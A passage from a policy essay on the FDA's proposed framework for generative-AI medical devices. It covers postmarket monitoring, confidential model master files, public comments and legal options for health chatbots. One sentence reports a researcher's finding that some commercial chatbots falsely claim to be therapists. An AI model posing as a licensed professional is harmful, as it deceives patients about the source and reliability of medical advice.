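The grid applies only to medical devices, and the paper doesn't settle which functions are devices. As Covington points out, the FDA says that "some or all" current uses of generative AI in healthcare may fall outside its focus, without saying which. A wrong insulin dose from ChatGPT would be about as dangerous as one from UpDoc, but only UpDoc is clearly subject to device rules.

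A federal health department spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI, the kind the paper discusses. Innolitics, however, treats UpDoc as a cleared device with a language model. The department and Innolitics probably define the category differently, since UpDoc's language model only handles the conversation. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with companies choosing tasks that do not trigger device rules.

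### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA's most important question is whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The maker could periodically repeat the original tests, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. The agency also asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, though those systems would need testing too.

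Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. A study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of people, and it can bankrupt a small company before the product earns anything. Monitoring continues as the model and its users change. Innolitics has an interest here because it helps companies get devices cleared, but it is right that if the maker replaces the model six months after launch, a study done before launch provides little evidence about the new one.

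Still, monitoring finds harm only after people have been exposed to it. Suppose a device seriously injures one user in 10,000. A study of 1,000 people would have only about a 10% chance of including even one such injury, so requiring the study would protect almost nobody from it. If the device then reached a million people, it would injure about 100, and monitoring could prevent later injuries only if someone connected the early ones to the device. Trading the study for monitoring makes sense if the maker starts with few users, actively looks for injuries and agrees in advance on what would stop the release. It makes little sense if the maker just waits for reports, because people report few chatbot errors.

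Lenz says the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to accept it, and that the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority. The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, argues that monitoring won't be widely adopted if it is too costly or burdensome, and that not every AI device needs it. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive expects the FDA to rely heavily on the companies for updates, which would leave them to find their own faults. ECRI's work for the FDA on evaluating devices in use could provide an outside check.

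The FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets companies collect real-world data without first getting the usual authorization. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The results could show whether companies monitor their products well when the FDA doesn't review them before sale.

### A confidential file on the underlying model

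A company that builds a device on someone else's model may not know how the maker trained the model or when it will change. The FDA asks whether model makers could voluntarily send it a confidential "master file". According to Hall Render, the file could describe the model's design, training data sources, known failures, results on health tests for different patient groups, safeguards and commitments about updates. With the model maker's permission, a device company could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents. The FDA already uses a similar system for drugs, which lets a maker of gel capsules keep its recipe secret from the drug companies that buy the capsules.

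The file could save several device companies from documenting the same model separately, but it would not clear the model for any medical use, and each company would still have to prove that its finished product was safe. It would help hospitals and ECRI less, because they could not read it, and it would have no obvious benefit for someone using ordinary ChatGPT. The FDA concedes that model makers have little reason to volunteer their secrets. Innolitics thinks a good file could help a model maker win customers among device companies. That may be reason enough for a model maker that wants their business, but device companies are a small market compared with the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT.

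### What the commenters want

The comment period closed on October 19. It drew more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*) from patients, care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This is true in some respects, because only the maker knows when the model changed and how many people use it. But a hospital chooses the task and the reviewer, and it should answer for those choices. The FDA can place regulatory duties on a maker, but the courts generally decide who pays an injured patient. New duties for device makers also wouldn't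 apply to the general-purpose chatbots on ECRI's list.

ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth providers, wants the FDA to compare a device with the care that a patient would realistically get without it. Pennic (2026) explains in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices* that patients in some rural and poor areas may wait several months for care or get none. The FDA has suggested a more demanding comparison, quoted in Digital Health Insights, which would measure many devices against a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care.

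ATA Action is right that a device can be worse than a good doctor and still help someone who has no doctor. But the realistic alternative to the device depends on the medical problem. For a rash it may be a six-month wait, while for crushing chest pain it is an ambulance, even in most places with few doctors. The alternative may also be a free general-purpose chatbot, so a device maker should have to show that its product is better than that. If the FDA compared devices only with no care, it could approve low-quality products for low-income patients.

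Business groups want to keep software that is not a device out of the framework. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to apply the legal definition of a device, with its exclusions, before it uses the grid. The Chamber argues that using generative AI or being used in a clinical setting should not by itself determine whether software is a device. This is correct under current law. It also suits the model makers among the businesses the Chamber consulted, because general-purpose chatbots would stay outside the framework.

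The Chamber's criticism of the grid is stronger. The FDA gives no clear criteria for where information becomes direction, so two companies could place the same product differently. If a small difference in placement led to much heavier duties, companies would design around the boundary instead of reducing the danger. The Chamber also objects to treating every function for patients as riskier. It is right that preparing questions for a later appointment is much safer than changing a medicine today. But a patient is usually less able than a doctor to notice a wrong dose, and the FDA should take that into account.

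Some patient advocates and ethicists disagree with the Chamber and want more oversight of chatbots. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants it whether or not companies market the chatbots for health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, called commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Their position fits the evidence about where patients get advice, but the FDA probably can't adopt it without a new law or a much broader reading of intended use.

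### What the law could do about products that are not devices

The first two options in the table already exist. The others would need new law, or at least a large change in how regulators read the current law.

| Option | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection law | Misleading safety claims and some unfair practices | Many wrong answers from a company that promises little | Slow cases, usually after the damage |
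| State chatbot laws | Particular conduct, such as posing as a doctor | Most ordinary wrong answers | Different rules in each state |
| Device status based on output | Any chatbot that gives individual medical advice | Models that people run on their own computers | Makers may block medical answers. |
| A clinician-style licence | Chatbots that do a clinician's work, including those that get worse | Errors that start with what the user leaves out | A new licensing body, and a definition of medical practice by software |
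| Reporting duties without device status | Serious harm and repeated faults that the maker learns about | Harm that nobody connects to a chatbot | Investigation, and some loss of privacy |

#### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without deciding whether a product is a medical device. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The FTC could therefore find a practice unfair before any patient had died, but it would have to count the patients a chatbot helps as well as those it hurts, which ECRI's ranking does not do.

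In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. It began another inquiry in the summer of 2026. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Axios, Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

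The 2026 inquiry covers much more than medical advice, and it is not a finding that anyone broke the law. It matters for patient safety because the FTC can compel companies to hand over incident records that ECRI can only ask for. But the FTC normally keeps such records confidential, so hospitals may learn nothing from them unless the agency brings a case. Under deception law, a company that calls its chatbot safe for medical questions also takes a greater legal risk than a competitor with the same error rate and a prominent disclaimer.

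#### State chatbot laws

States have written narrower rules. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 489 has barred AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. An older California law, Assembly Bill 3030, requires clinics and hospitals to label AI-written clinical messages to patients unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. In 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional provides it.

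The California laws are easy to follow and address real deception. A researcher told an FDA advisory meeting that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. But a chatbot that truthfully calls itself an AI can still give the wrong insulin dose. The Illinois law would prevent more bad advice than the California laws, but it would also remove a service from people who may not find a therapist. Differences between states also make compliance harder. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, told MedTech Dive that companies would face a patchwork of rules unless the FDA leads.

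#### Device status based on output

Congress could define software as a device whenever it gives someone individual advice on diagnosis or treatment, whatever its maker claims. This would end the difference in how the law treats UpDoc and ChatGPT, but it would also cover AI search engines and could lead makers to block medical answers.

A milder version would exempt general-purpose chatbots from review before sale but apply the FDA's reporting and recall rules to them. The agency already exempts many low-risk devices from that review, so there is precedent. But some of a chatbot's answers are not low-risk, and Congress would have to explain why a dedicated insulin app needs clearance when a chatbot that recommends the same dose does not.

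#### A licence like a clinician's

*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarizes a proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* to license AI as states license clinicians. According to the proposal, general-purpose models probably already meet the definition of a device but remain largely unregulated, and licensing would be more agile. A model might have to pass an examination, work under supervision and renew its licence regularly, and it could lose the licence for poor performance. The FDA's paper borrows the idea of testing competence but doesn't propose a licence.

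The comparison with doctors is useful for products that answer open-ended questions, but it has limits. A faulty model can repeat the same mistake in millions of conversations at once, whereas a bad doctor harms one practice's patients. An update can also make a model behave like a different one, and doctors don't change in that way. In the Oxford trial, the chatbots already did well on the written cases, so a high examination score would not have helped the people using them.

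A licensing scheme also needs a rule about which chatbots must be licensed. A rule covering only products sold for clinical work would again exempt ChatGPT, while a rule covering every chatbot that discusses symptoms would force most of them to stop until they qualified. Legal authority is also a problem, because states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

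#### Reporting without device status

The most useful new law would require large chatbot companies to report serious health incidents even if their products are not devices. The EU's AI Act already does this for the most capable models. An American version could require companies to report to the FDA or a safety body such as ECRI, and to publish how many health conversations they handle so that readers could compare the number of incidents with the amount of use. The law should also cover near misses that show a repeatable fault, because a company can correct a bad answer about electrodes before anyone is burned.

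This duty would not prove that any chatbot is safe, and companies would still miss harm that nobody reported to them. Hospitals would need a simple way to notify companies, with legal protection like that for reports to patient safety organizations. But the duty would not require anyone to test every possible question before launch, or give companies much reason to make their chatbots refuse medical questions.

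The main danger is to privacy. A company that searched everyone's conversations for signs of injury would read intimate details about people who never agreed to it, and some of them might stop telling the chatbot facts it needs to answer safely. The law should therefore begin with incidents that users, families and clinicians report to the company, and require the company to save the relevant conversation and model version for each one.
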